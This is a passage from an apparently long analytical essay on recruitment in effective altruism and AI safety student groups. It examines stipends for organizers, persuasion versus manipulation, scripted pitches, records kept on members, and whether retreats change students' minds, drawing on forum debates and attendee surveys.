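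Student leaders elsewhere have turned down much smaller payments. The Rice Thresher's *Start by paying the students who need it most* (2023) describes a motion to pay members of Rice University's student senate about $8 a session, up to $200 a year. The student representatives rejected it almost unanimously. The newspaper's editorial board agreed, arguing that limited money should go first to lowering barriers for low-income students.

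Some commenters on Banerjee's post disagreed that paying student organizers is odd. One said that the serious clubs on their campus, including environmental and Christian groups, paid students or hired interns. Others mentioned university chaplains and the paid officers of British and Australian student unions.

A more serious objection is that pay can change what people believe. One commenter explained how this could happen without dishonesty. An organizer who expects more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting effective altruism broadly will lean towards AI safety. Promoting one view while holding another is uncomfortable, so the organizer may slowly come to believe what they promote, without noticing. If many of the movement's later staff started as paid organizers, the bias would add up. The commenter did not say that organizers should go unpaid, but thought it safer to pay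 too little than too much.

David Manheim argued in a November 2022 post, *EA is a global community—but should it be?*, that if people can earn good money by professing EA ideas, the fact that someone professes them is little reason to trust that person.

The direct evidence that organizers felt this pressure comes from one person. A former organizer at another university commented on Banerjee's post that they were quite certain they could have got funding from CEA by falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety or existential risk. They never tried, so the comment shows only what they thought the funder wanted.

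Another worry is that high pay attracts people who mainly want the money, and a student club has few ways to detect or remove them. A commenter replied that nobody advertises these positions like ordinary campus jobs. Organizers must already be working the hours before they apply to the funder and pass an interview, so someone interested only in money would first have to get deeply involved in the club.

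Organizers disagreed about whether pay made them work harder. Banerjee said it did not make him take the role more seriously. Another organizer replied that unpaid organizing had felt like a distraction from more important things, and that they at least doubled their hours once they were paid. McCurdy, who had worked several part-time jobs at college, said pay let her spend that time on her group instead. All three may be right, since pay mainly frees up time for students who would otherwise need another job.

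That would favour Banerjee's proposal to pay according to need, although McCurdy said that need is hard to track. By August 2023, CEA no longer offered its own stipends unless organizers asked for them, and it was considering ending them. Most undergraduates who run AI safety groups are now unlikely to face this problem, since Kairos does not pay them stipends.

Even if paying organizers gets them to work more hours, they might spend the extra time listening to Alice or recruiting more Bobs. An hourly wage doesn't in itself reward conversions. The incentive Besceli describes arises when the next grant depends on how many members changed careers, so it would also affect an unpaid organizer who needed money for events.

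### Is the count really to blame?

An organizer from the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, accepted much of Hawking's description but disagreed about the cause. In a reply to *Bad Omens*, he wrote that most group leaders are overstretched and have only a few hours a week for the group, so they talk to people who already agree, which is easier. He considered CEA's definition of a highly engaged member too vague to put much pressure on anyone, and most student groups too chaotic to optimize for anything. He recommended giving groups more resources so that organizers have time for people like Alice.

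He asked for counterexamples, and there are some, such as CEA's campus specialists, who worked under an explicit benchmark. Banerjee's account fits neither explanation neatly. After hosting a retreat for students from four universities, he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take effective altruism seriously. He knew that wasn't necessarily the goal, and he mentions no funder who had asked for it. His target came from his idea of what good organizers do, which a change in CEA's metrics might not have altered.

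William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, also thought the problem went beyond any official metric. Commenting on Banerjee's post, he wrote that people want their local group to succeed, and that new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

Alice and Bob are the weakest part of the argument. A commenter on Hawking's post called them "the merest speculation" and said that someone could just as easily invent a Cindy and a Dennis, where effective altruism attracts the independent-minded sceptic and the aimless believer prefers another student group. The commenter added that organizers who work hard to avoid seeming like a cult might lose talented recruits. Hawking also calls the model speculative, and says that student groups might look roughly as they do now even if they were driving away the wrong people.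 This is a good reason to follow up with those who leave, and it means that the absence of visible damage isn't evidence for or against the theory.

Hawking concedes that a focus on commitment broadly makes sense for AI safety. The pushy method in the numerical example produces more value if ordinary recruits are useful and sceptics are only slightly more useful. But Hawking believes, without offering data, that a few unusually good reasoners produce most of the value in AI safety. If so, losing one Alice could harm the field more than gaining several Bobs would help it. Some sceptics also stay, as they did in the AI safety group at the University of Southern California.

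Hawking also has a reason to value Alice that doesn't depend on her research ability. Most groups in history, including those that tried hard to find the truth, have been wrong about something significant, so this movement probably is too. Hawking therefore thinks a sound new criticism is worth far more than one more committed member.

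## Were students asked to weigh arguments or led to a set conclusion?

Organizers officially asked students to weigh arguments, but some students felt led to a conclusion, and the training materials for organizers help explain why. Most of this evidence comes from EA groups. The rest is a post about AI safety outreach and some advice, experiences and votes from AI safety organizers.

The syllabus for the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* lists its core goal as introducing principles and "thinking tools". It also offers arguments for working on particular problems, but notes that people in the movement disagree about how to divide resources between them. *Running Program Sessions*, a guide for facilitators of an eight-week EA course, similarly describes their role as getting participants to talk to each other, not teaching. In the first session, facilitators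 ask everyone to work out why others disagree instead of trying to win.

### Explaining, persuading and manipulating

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking complains that many organizers seemed to see their job as persuading people of certain truths and coaxing them into certain careers. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make those moves.

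An explanation succeeds if the student understands the argument and the main objections to it, whether or not the student agrees. Persuasion seeks agreement by giving reasons the student can check and reject. Manipulation gets around the student's judgement, for instance by hiding relevant facts or making friendship depend on the answer. Hawking thinks free pizza at a discussion group is fine. But if students get respect and friends only by saying that AI safety is a big deal, some will say it for that reason.

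A commenter on Hawking's post defended persuasion, arguing that it is odd for someone who believes an action could have horrific effects to explain this and then add that nobody needs to change their mind. The commenter would rather speakers say that they want to persuade people and then make their case. Another commenter agreed, but disliked it when near-strangers did this unexpectedly. Students who sign up to explore an open question do not expect the one-sided case they would hear at a debate.

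Hawking says organizers should not do anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. Since organizers can lose their sense of what other students find normal, Hawking suggests asking a few friends outside the movement. This rule works well against manipulation that depends on secrecy, but it is less useful against one-sided arguments, which hardly anyone would call creepy.

### Scripts

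Jeyapragasan's *Intro to Effective Altruism Presentation Script (~35 Min Version)* gives organizers a complete talk, including where to pause, for an event with questions afterwards. It is written in the first person and includes the author's account of a difficult time at school. Personal passages are in bold, with a note that speakers should probably change them. A speaker who left them unchanged would be telling someone else's life story as their own, which would clearly fail Hawking's test.

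Most of the talk is open persuasion. In one example, a donor considers splitting $1,000 equally between lung cancer screening and malaria nets. $500 would buy scans for about two people, who would gain about ten days of life on average, or 50 nets, which would protect about 100 children for three years. The speaker calls it "deeply unjust" to choose the scans. A listener can check the figures and dispute the moral conclusion.

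More troublingly, the speaker later says that neglected causes often look weird, so a weird idea can be especially important to take seriously. Some good causes did once look weird, but many bad ideas do too, and a listener who follows this advice loses a reason to be cautious.

One of Hawking's friends said he would "run far" if someone tried to recruit him to almost any group with a speech someone else had written. This surprised several commenters. One had assumed that Hawking meant scripts for private conversations, and saw nothing wrong with a standard talk, which a local climate group might also get from its national office. Another replied that organizers used scripts for small-group discussions as well. The setting matters because people in a conversation, unlike an audience at a prepared talk, expect a response to what they say.

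Organizers also used scripts at recruitment stalls. Cundy's *High Frequency Pitching*, a set of slides for student and local groups, explains how to collect as many email addresses as possible. The number of "sales" equals the number of people approached times the fraction who sign up, so a good pitch should also be fast, ideally 10 to 20 seconds. One version is a series of questions almost anyone would answer yes to, starting with whether the person wants to make the world a better place. After the last yes, the organizer offers them a laptop to enter their address. Cundy equates collecting 100 to 200 addresses an hour with donating more than $2,000 an hour to CEA, or very roughly $10 to $20 an address.

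People expect to be asked for their email address at a stall, so a fast pitch is annoying at worst. But Cundy also suggests a sign-up sheet where people can opt out of other organizations' mailing lists, and advises organizers not to encourage opting out. That relies on people not noticing, and many would mind if they knew. Still, the slides are undated and concern stalls, where nobody has time to form a view about AI.

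### Records of private conversations

Hawking also objected to organizers who logged the details of conversations in a CRM without asking. Hawking found that some were surprised anyone would mind, but did not estimate how many groups did this.

*EA Groups CRM*, a system that Effective Altruism Norway built for one-to-one coaching, shows how much such a record could contain. Each "candidate" has a folder with notes from every meeting and a to-do list. Organizers can use a model from CEA to score candidates from one to three on resources, dedication and "realisation", and see the averages on a dashboard. They can also mark someone as a possible success story.

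The system lets organizers protect candidates' privacy by using code names and keeping the list of real names elsewhere. Candidates at EA Norway filled in a form before their first meeting, so they knew the group was collecting some information, but they may not have known about the dedication score. EA Norway is a national organization, and the existence of its software does not show that student groups used it or kept records secretly.

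Several commenters on Hawking's post thought record-keeping was normal. Fraternities track who comes to their events, and student newspapers track who has written enough articles to join the staff. A former sorority recruiter said that her group kept the same kind of record, called a "Potential New Member Sheet". Another commenter first thought that keeping a CRM was basic good practice, then realized that the leaders of their own student group had probably never had one and that they would have found it a bit creepy, but ended up in favour because student groups find it so hard to survive changes of leadership.

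The best defence came from someone who organizes a group outside EA that discusses sensitive subjects. This organizer explains that they would like to introduce the person to members with similar interests, and asks whether they may take notes to share with those members. Another commenter suggested telling people what the group records and offering to delete it at any time.

These practices differ a lot under Hawking's rule. Few people would object to an attendance list or to notes they had agreed to, but many would object to learning that a friendly student had rated their dedication two out of three after meeting them for coffee. Permission to take notes for introductions does not cover such a rating.

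One commenter called secret records "borderline illegal" in Europe. When someone asked why the "legitimate interest" provision of European data protection law would not cover them, the commenter said they had only a lay understanding and might be wrong.

### What happened to objections

The friend of Hawking's whose criticisms went unanswered at a fellowship later called something else "too EA". He meant that it seemed to invite people to make their own choice while pushing them in a particular direction.

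A facilitator can pass over an objection innocently, since a group with 90 minutes has to move on at some point. It becomes a problem when the facilitator builds on the disputed claim and never comes back to it. *Running Program Sessions* sensibly suggests writing down what the group is confused about and looking it up before the next meeting. It also suggests that when everyone agrees, the facilitator should ask for reasons why they might be wrong.

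However, the same guide supplies answers to some of its discussion questions. In the first week, participants discuss James Orbinski, who had to choose which patients to treat when there were far too many casualties. One question is whether people deciding how to do good should therefore prioritize in the same way, and the printed answer is "Yes!" If a student replied that choosing a career is not much like emergency medicine, a facilitator with the printed answer could easily treat the objection as a misunderstanding.

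The guide also notes that critics found one of the course's sources too favourable to deworming, a treatment for parasites that EA groups often use as an example of cost-effective aid. According to the guide, facilitators should read about the dispute in case it comes up, though this probably won't happen often. If the purpose is to weigh evidence, the facilitator should raise the dispute even if no student does. Jeyapragasan's talk presents deworming as about 20 times as effective per dollar as free uniforms at raising school attendance in rural Kenya, and doesn't mention the dispute.

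Leading a discussion well is difficult. A commenter on Hawking's post said they had led Bible study groups badly, and that people in those groups encouraged discussion but never really approved of it. The commenter described having to allow disagreement, keep to the topic and point out the best answers, all at once. The joke about Bible study is that the correct answer is always "God", "Jesus" or "the Bible", and the commenter did not want the stock answers in EA groups to become "AI", "existential risk" and "randomised controlled trials".

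Another commenter shared Hawking's worry about putting off potential AI safety researchers. This commenter expected facilitators to admit what they don't know and take the question seriously, not to have a perfect reply.

### The Columbia fellowship, week by week

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee parodies the introductory fellowship as he saw it at Columbia. The table lists his version next to the weekly topics in *Running Program Sessions*, which is not specific to Columbia's course.

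| Week | Topic in the facilitator guide | Banerjee's parody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The effectiveness mindset | You can change the world with your time and money! |
| 2 | Differences in impact | Some charities are much better than others! |
| 3 | Expanding our compassion | Let's empathize with animals! |
| 4 | Longtermism | The world might end, and this matters more than everything so far! |
| 5 | Existential risk | Care about future beings, and if that sounds weird, take ideas more seriously! |
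| 6 | Emerging technologies | AI will kill everyone, and you should work on it! |
| 7 | Increasing the accuracy of our judgements | Tell us what you think, but expect a lecture if you criticize EA! |
| 8 | Putting it into practice | Go to a conference, a retreat or the San Francisco Bay Area! |

Banerjee says he is "obviously exaggerating", but thinks the parody is close to the real dynamics, especially when the facilitator is new and excited. The guide's topics follow the order he describes, except in weeks four and five. Many courses start with easier ideas, so the order alone is not a sign of manipulation. But the week on judgement comes after the most disputed claims and just before students decide what to do next.

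He also writes that, after the course, students who preferred global health or animal welfare may wrongly conclude that there is no place for them, which leaves the group more focused on AI.

Banerjee suspects that he overestimates facilitators' influence, and thinks that most people who become highly engaged already had similar worldviews. If he is right, the fellowship selects like-minded people more than it changes people's minds. That would weaken the criticism that facilitators talk students into their beliefs, but the group would still end up with one view, and newcomers would see it as the consensus.

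He felt this consensus himself when he stopped prioritizing AI safety. People expected him to explain why, but nobody asked those who did prioritize it for their reasons. Some commenters remembered senior members of the movement pressing them when they agreed for sloppy reasons, though one thought that student leaders were less demanding. Another had met a fairly new member of a university group who said they "should" believe that longtermism or AI safety was the top cause. When the commenter asked what they actually prioritized, the member said mental health.

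A CEA employee who worked on its online courses pointed out that the curriculum already included readings on moral progress and a long list of other possible causes. The employee guessed that much of the problem came from how people treated each other, which better readings would not fix.

### One-sided arguments for AI safety

Later in August 2023, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised similar concerns about AI safety clubs, workshops and retreats. Its author had drafted it in December 2022 and hoped weak arguments had become less common since, as more people outside the field took the risk seriously. The post describes ways outreach could go wrong but does not document particular cases.

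One example is the selective use of expert surveys. If half of the researchers in a survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher, an organizer might report that result without adding that experts disagree widely. The claim would be true, but students may not consider that the other half put the chance lower.

Organizers may also present disputed premises as settled. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and power, because these are useful for almost any goal. The post warns against calling this inevitable on the assumption that an AI system will try to maximize its reward, the score developers use to train it. Some researchers dispute that assumption, because training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it pursue them.

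Students can make the problem worse by deferring to the readings or the facilitator if they feel they are supposed to find the arguments for AI safety correct. Some skim the texts and come away believing the conclusion without understanding the argument. Others notice they are confused but accept the conclusion anyway.

Hawking's rule would catch almost none of this, because nobody finds a skimmed reading creepy. The post warns that people who believe something for bad reasons will do bad research, since misunderstanding the problem leads to useless solutions.

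The author also gives reasons these worries may be overrated. People might do useful work without their own view of why AI is dangerous. If everyone has to think the question through, some may only become confused and do nothing. Organizers may have better uses for their time, and standards of reasoning may already be good enough. Researchers disagree so much that it can be hard to tell bad reasoning from different starting assumptions.

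The point about useful work is convincing for an engineer who joins a team with a well-chosen project, but less so for someone who has to choose a research direction. It doesn't help a student whose reason for joining a reading group was to find out whether the danger is real. Disagreement among researchers is a reason to be slow to accuse others of bad reasoning, but it is also a reason for facilitators not to present one answer as settled.

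### How much does a student need to understand?

Banerjee thought something had probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI finished the EA fellowship believing that AI safety was the most important issue. A commenter asked whether people also need a background in climate science to prioritize climate change, or in development economics to prioritize global poverty.

Banerjee had tried to avoid this problem by making an exception for mainstream causes, which a student already has good reason to take seriously. The commenter called that deference to wider society, which does not choose its causes very reliably either. But a student can rely on broad agreement among climate scientists that climate change is serious, while AI experts disagree much more about the chance of catastrophe. This disagreement is a reason for a student to be less confident about AI, but it doesn't mean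 only computer scientists can have a view.

Another commenter suggested it would be better to test whether students can give their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they have heard. Some fellowships may do well by that standard. Someone who had attended Arete seminars at Ivy League universities reported hearing fairly sophisticated evaluation of the arguments.

CEA says it applies a similar test to organizers. In her reply to Banerjee, Jessica McCurdy wrote that her team most often declined to support a group because its organizers agreed with EA ideas without really understanding them or the important arguments about them. CEA told these applicants to read more and apply again. In interviews, her team gave applicants several counterarguments to see how they responded. It sometimes accepted people who knew they didn't understand an important argument, because students are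 still learning. McCurdy acknowledged that the team sometimes accepted the wrong people.

This is a serious attempt to deal with the problem, and McCurdy expected most campus clubs to have lower standards. But she gave no figures for how many groups CEA turned down. An organizer who can answer counterarguments in an interview may also still dismiss them in a busy session, and the process covered only groups that wanted CEA's support.

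### Saying what the group is for

Students can decide whether to hear a case for AI safety only if they know they will be hearing one. A 2022 guide to starting AI safety groups advised organizers to publicize a reading group to computer science students. Its author would probably have left "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to appear more mainstream.

The organizers at the University of Buenos Aires did something similar. They described their course as an exploration of AI's risks and its effects on society, without emphasizing catastrophe at first, and the readings gradually introduced the heavier topics. A physics professor who came to learn how to reduce bias in her research found AI safety a much bigger subject than she had expected. She became a regular, so she evidently didn't mind the broader focus, but a student who had given up several evenings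 to learn about bias might have minded.

By 2024, organizers were more willing to mention existential or catastrophic risk in advertising. About 15 AI safety organizers took part in the discussion at that year's workshop, and the vote was 9 to 0.5 in favor of mentioning it explicitly. They still allowed a lot of freedom in the wording, accepting phrases such as "risks from advanced AI", which a student could take to mean problems like biased hiring software.

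The organizers also voted 8 to 3.5 against a statement that they should be as truthful as possible in their outreach, including being "doomy", and eight wanted to discuss it further. The statement combined two questions, whether to be truthful and whether to be doomy, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against honesty. An organizer might have voted no to hide how worried they were. Another might not have been that worried, or might have thought that a gloomy tone would give students a false impression. The count doesn't show which of these reasons was most common.

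EA groups have a harder time being open about this, because their courses cover many causes and their organizers may see the choice between them as an open question. A new organizer who commented on Banerjee's post proposed a shorter introductory course, with longtermism as an optional extra. Another organizer replied that it was more honest to keep existential risk and AI in the main course, because students would otherwise see AI jobs on the movement's job boards later and wonder why nobody had mentioned the subject. That organizer's group kept the readings on why advanced AI might be hard to control but made the ones about AI careers optional.

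## Do retreats change minds for bad reasons?

Organizers and critics agree that some students change their plans after a retreat but disagree about why. Supporters think a weekend away gives students time to act on ideas they already find convincing. Banerjee thinks it leads them to accept claims they have had no chance to check. This dispute was about EA retreats, but the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT run similar weekends.

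### What happens at a retreat

*Should we call them something other than retreats?* (Rockwell, 2022) quotes an organizer who defines a retreat as a gathering of people with a common interest who share a space for a weekend or a week. Harvard's EA group held one in spring 2022. Fifty people registered and about 32 came. They played board games on Friday night. On Saturday they hiked, then chose between walking in pairs and attending workshops on topics such as forecasting and AI policy. That evening they discussed each person's most important problem in small groups, followed by a hot tub and a fire pit. Sunday ended with a session on careers.

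Trevor Levin, who helped run that weekend, thought retreats might deserve to be a university group's top priority. In *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (Levin, 2022), he writes that people in the movement kept telling him they had broadly agreed with effective altruism for some time but carried on with other work until a retreat made them realize they should change their lives. Levin attributes this to weekly fellowships feeling like classes, where students are used to discussing ideas without acting on them. He also thinks high-achieving students choose careers that fit their sense of who they are, so they need to feel safe before they can change direction.

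After one retreat, building the EA community became one of his own top two priorities, and after another event he moved from biosecurity towards AI policy and movement work.

Levin recommended at least one night away and preferably two, many one-to-one conversations, and a natural setting, ideally with a visible horizon. When a commenter asked how many people change their plans, Levin guessed that 5–10% of attendees make a major shift, while the typical attendee gets slightly more involved. At the Harvard retreat, 5–10% would be two or three people. The commenter had made many connections at such events but had not become noticeably more motivated.

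### How many newcomers to invite

Levin wanted newcomers to make up less than half of a retreat. *A model for engagement growth in universities* is stricter, with about 10–30% of places for promising newcomers and the rest for people who are as committed as possible. Nikola was unsure about the ratio and asked readers for their views, since going from 10% to 20% would double the number of newcomers who get to meet committed members.

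Nikola's reason for the limit was that too many newcomers might form pockets and "amplify epistemically unsound objections". Beginners can reinforce each other's misunderstandings, and it helps to have someone around who has read more. But the limit also works against good objections. If four newcomers are among 36 committed members and one of them spots a real flaw, few people are inclined to take it up, and the committed members judge whether it is sound.

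### Banerjee's two retreats

Banerjee enjoyed the San Francisco conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one meetings and felt welcome. At the retreat for longtermist organizers that followed, he felt "totally lost". People talked about ideas he had never heard of, and he nodded and occasionally said they made sense. After each conversation he told himself not to change his mind too much. But nearly everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritized it.

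In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the author writes that it took him several months to "sober up". He reread criticisms of effective altruism and decided that he had been duped.

He later hosted a retreat for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, all of whom were still taking the introductory fellowship or had just finished it. He thought they got on well, but he counted the retreat as a failure because he convinced nobody.

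He changed his mind at a retreat full of committed people, while the retreat he hosted was full of newcomers and changed nobody's mind. Nikola's model predicts this difference. It also fits Banerjee's theory, because newcomers have less reason to hide their doubts among other newcomers. But the retreats differed in other ways too, and experienced members may explain the arguments better. Still, the retreat he hosted shows that a weekend away isn't enough by itself to convert people.

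### How the setting could persuade people

Banerjee argues that retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system", meaning the habits that normally protect people from bad arguments. He describes a process with five steps:

1. The retreat is in an unfamiliar place, so newcomers feel uncomfortable and don't want to stand out.
2. Disagreeing with the organizers would make them stand out, so they keep quiet. They may also play down their doubts in order to belong.
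3. Other people make confident claims about subjects that the newcomers know little about.
4. Newcomers have no time to check these claims. They are there to meet people, so they can't spend the evening in their rooms reading counterarguments.
5. They end up trusting the people around them and go home with unusually strong beliefs. If they look into the other side later, they have to overcome that starting point.

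The second step can also strengthen the fifth. If several newcomers hide their doubts, each of them hears more agreement than there really is.

Many small conversations can add up to a large change in belief. As an invented example, suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that AI safety is the most important cause, and assumes that people are 1.5 times as likely to say it is if that is true as if it is false. After ten people say so, the student's estimate rises to about 75%. That would be reasonable if all ten had reached their views independently. But if they all got the view from the same few essays, they may count as only one piece of evidence, in which case the estimate should have risen only to about 7%.

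Suppose the student goes home and reads a strong counterargument that cuts the odds by three quarters. The estimate falls from 75% to 43%, when it should be about 2%. The student has responded correctly to the counterargument but is still far too confident. This matches Banerjee's experience of being convinced by the end of the weekend despite being careful after each conversation.

An organizer at Tufts University, partly inspired by Levin's post, ran a four-day retreat in Maine that gave newcomers very little time to check what they were told. Five beginners covered global health, animal welfare, existential risk and AI in a single day, with no reading in advance. In the feedback, two people suggested adding some. The organizer expected people to be most open to new ideas on the last night and treated that night as the high point of the retreat. The programme also included a session where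 everyone discussed their biggest criticisms of effective altruism.

Levin and Banerjee describe many of the same features of retreats but judge them differently. Levin thinks inertia holds back students who accept an argument but don't act on it, and that a retreat removes this obstacle. Banerjee thinks their reluctance can be sensible. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that acting on the full implications of a new idea is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. Alexander makes an exception for very rational people because they are better at telling which ideas are wrong.

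Levin's view is more convincing when a student has read both sides, agrees, and keeps putting off a decision, and Banerjee's is more convincing when the student first heard the argument on Friday.

### Replies to Banerjee

McCurdy agreed that the effects of retreats vary a lot and that organizers could make them more humble and welcoming. She apologized to Banerjee, who had attended one of her team's events. But she rejected the idea that retreats work mainly by disabling people's judgement. In her view, students rarely have time in ordinary life to think about big ideas and what to do about them, and a retreat gives them that time. It also lets them meet people who have already changed their careers, which makes a career change seem possible.

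One attendee found her first few retreats intense and often felt she didn't belong. She thought that was bad, but she didn't regret going and found the retreats hugely valuable. She was glad to have another community to return to, where people could challenge the ideas, and she strongly recommends that others have one.

That recommendation partly answers Banerjee's argument, since sceptical friends can raise objections a student didn't hear at the retreat. It helps least when students have made the group their whole social life, as Banerjee, who wrote that he felt he had found his people, nearly had.

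Another reply came from someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. They said CFAR deliberately made its workshops intense so that people would be open to changing their minds. The commenter thought this was risky, but was impressed that CFAR used the openness only to teach ways of thinking. Many of the staff were extremely worried about existential risk, yet the commenter never heard them discuss how to apply the techniques to AI safety.

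This reply supports Banerjee's claim that an intense setting makes people receptive, and suggests avoiding promoting a conclusion while they are in that state. An AI safety retreat can't follow this rule completely, because its subject already implies that the danger is worth working on, but it could leave open how large the danger is and whether a particular student should work on it. The commenter was disturbed to hear that EA groups were using such settings to promote a cause, and became much less supportive of continuing the university programmes as they were.

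Levin withdrew his recommendation in August 2023, the same month as Banerjee's post. He wrote that there was "some merit" to the post's criticism of retreats, and that they cost more than he had realized. He now thought groups should concentrate on helping people learn and become excellent at useful work. He still thought some retreats, which he preferred to call workshops, were worth running, but he wanted each to have a specific purpose and audience, such as introducing people interested in AI policy to those who work on it in Washington.

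### The Harvard and MIT workshops

By then, Levin had also helped organize retreats for AI safety groups. In autumn 2022, he and Jeyapragasan ran two for the Harvard and MIT groups, with 85 attendees in total. They invited many of the keenest introductory fellows, as well as guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety research organization) and Open Philanthropy. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* calls the retreats "unusually impactful" because several participants at each said they were significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI safety or a related field. The organizers did not report how many said this or what they did later.

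The two groups now hold a weekend retreat every semester, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page. At some retreats, participants have replicated research papers or built a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) from scratch. These exercises leave less room for deference than a talk about when superintelligence will arrive, because students can see for themselves whether their code works.

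In April 2025, students from several universities attended a workshop at a wooded site in Essex, Massachusetts. The speakers included two professors, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. CAIAC's *News*, from an AI safety group at Columbia, describes "a relaxing weekend full of wonderful conversations". Introductory fellows still attend these workshops, according to the Harvard group's page for applicants, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

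Confidentiality rules can make it harder to check claims afterwards. HAIST's *AI Policy Workshop* page, written by the same Harvard group under an earlier name, told participants in a March 2024 workshop to follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not say who said it. The organizers also asked them not to repeat anything that only a few people could have told them. Such rules help professionals speak freely. But a student who wants a professor's opinion of a surprising claim can't say who made it, and may not be able to repeat the claim at all.

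A student from Carnegie Mellon University attended the workshop in late March 2026 and described it in a blog post, *Are we cooked?*. On the flight there, the student wrote down some views they already held, including that companies exaggerated the AI race with China to escape regulation, that the world wouldn't end in five years, and that students shouldn't drop out. The student was also "very anti-company in general".

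On the first evening, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience how likely they thought it was that AI would kill more than a billion people in various scenarios. By that night, the student was starting to see reasons to work at a leading AI company and thought working at OpenAI might be acceptable with good intentions. The student spent almost all the time from 10 a.m. on Saturday to 5 a.m. on Sunday thinking and talking to people, and later fell ill. Several speakers argued that AI might automate research within two or three years.

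The student went home believing there were real reasons to expect this, but was still uncertain about superintelligence, still wanted full regulation, and still planned to go to graduate school. A professor at the workshop had advised people to start a PhD only when they have something they need to teach others, so the student considered working elsewhere first.

Much of this fits Banerjee's description. The workshop was away from campus, confident people argued that time was short, and the student can hardly have had time to check their claims. But disagreeing seems to have been easier for the student. The student argued with others about timelines and academic careers, including on the bus back, and found that many researchers shared the wish for regulation. The student also arrived with firm opinions and belonged to a campus AI safety group, while Banerjee was new to nearly everything.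 The student felt "alone" for several days afterwards, and learned that others feel the same after these workshops.

The post is unusual because the student recorded some views before the retreat. However, the student wrote the final entry on the journey home, so it can't show which changes lasted.

### What attendee surveys show

Four EA groups in the American Midwest surveyed people before and after a joint retreat in April 2022. The survey showed clearer growth in friendships than change in career plans. On average, respondents felt comfortable asking 6.4 people in the movement for a favour before the retreat and 12.5 afterwards. Before the retreat, eight of 21 people gave themselves at least an 80% chance of pursuing a high-impact career, and afterwards three of seven did. With so few answers, and with Sunday's sessions cancelled because of COVID, the survey could easily have missed a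 real change in plans. One respondent also worried about having few doubts about effective altruism.

Organizers can also misjudge a retreat's effect if they go by the mood. The Tufts organizer thought the students in Maine were more excited than any fellowship group, but their feedback scores were similar to those from ordinary fellowships.

The organizers of one AI safety retreat followed up with participants after four months, and 36 of them (about 54%) replied. Seven said that the retreat had influenced which area they chose to work in, and 26 had made useful connections. One person had left a job to move into AI safety, and another had decided to stay with a topic after considering a change. If the retreat didn't influence the choices of anyone who didn't reply, it influenced those of about one participant in ten. These answers show that some effects last, but people can't easily tell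 whether an argument or the people around them persuaded them.

A study of an EAGx conference used a comparison group and found no significant effect on behaviour after six months. But only about 5% of the comparison group responded, and a conference is less immersive than a retreat.

The Global Challenges Project planned six three-day workshops for 2025, according to *Apply to attend a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2025*. Kairos, which has since taken over, advertised another in Oxford for university students in the listing *2026 Global Challenges Project Workshop*. Topaz announced the takeover and wrote that the workshops had a strong record of motivating talented people, but did not publish the data behind this claim.

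People can also change their minds quickly without going on a retreat. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a one-hour event at Harvard. Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, gave a short talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

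So a newcomer who becomes more worried at a retreat might have reacted the same way to a lecture. The result also fits Banerjee's point that people are easier to sway on unfamiliar subjects, although newcomers also have more to learn from an argument they haven't heard before. More worryingly, the newcomers' confidence in their answers rose more than anyone else's, after an hour with no time to check anything. The answers were anonymous, which limits social pressure. But only four of the 89 people in the main analysis were undergraduates, one of the researchers was the speaker, and the researchers did not repeat the questions later.

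### How to tell argument from setting

Organizers could ask attendees for anonymous probability estimates before a retreat, on the last day and six months later. If the setting caused most of the change in attendees' views, estimates should rise during the weekend and fall once people are back among other friends. A lasting change would be harder to interpret, because people who made friends at the retreat may still be influenced by them.

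A better test would be to choose attendees by lottery when more students apply than a retreat can take, and offer the others the same talks on campus, with evenings at home and time to read. Any difference between the groups would then come from the retreat itself, though the cause could still be the time for reflection that McCurdy describes. Organizers should therefore also ask everyone to explain the best objection to their own view. People should get better at this if reflection is responsible, whereas pressure should make them more confident without this improvement.

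Organizers could also test this by running the same programme twice, once with committed guests and once with half of those guests replaced by equally knowledgeable sceptics. If newcomers mostly adopt the majority view both times, they are probably responding more to the people around them than to the arguments.

Most campus groups are too small to run the lottery alone. To reliably detect a rise in major career changes from 5% to 10%, they would need roughly 430 students in each arm of the lottery, about ten times the average attendance at the 2022 Harvard and MIT retreats. Several universities could pool their results, or they could measure changes in probability estimates, which would probably require fewer people.

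## How far do fellowships change what students believe and intend?

The few existing measurements show small average changes in career plans, which may be partly due to uninterested students dropping out. No campus AI safety group appears to have compared its fellows with similar students who did not take the course. Organizers who defended the recruitment funnel and critics who attacked it both assumed that the courses change people.

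### The survey at British Columbia

The most direct evidence comes from UBC AI Safety, a group two students founded at the University of British Columbia for the 2024–25 academic year. In the first term, they accepted 32 of 58 applicants to an introductory course. After the first and the seventh, final session, participants anonymously rated their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale from strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (5).

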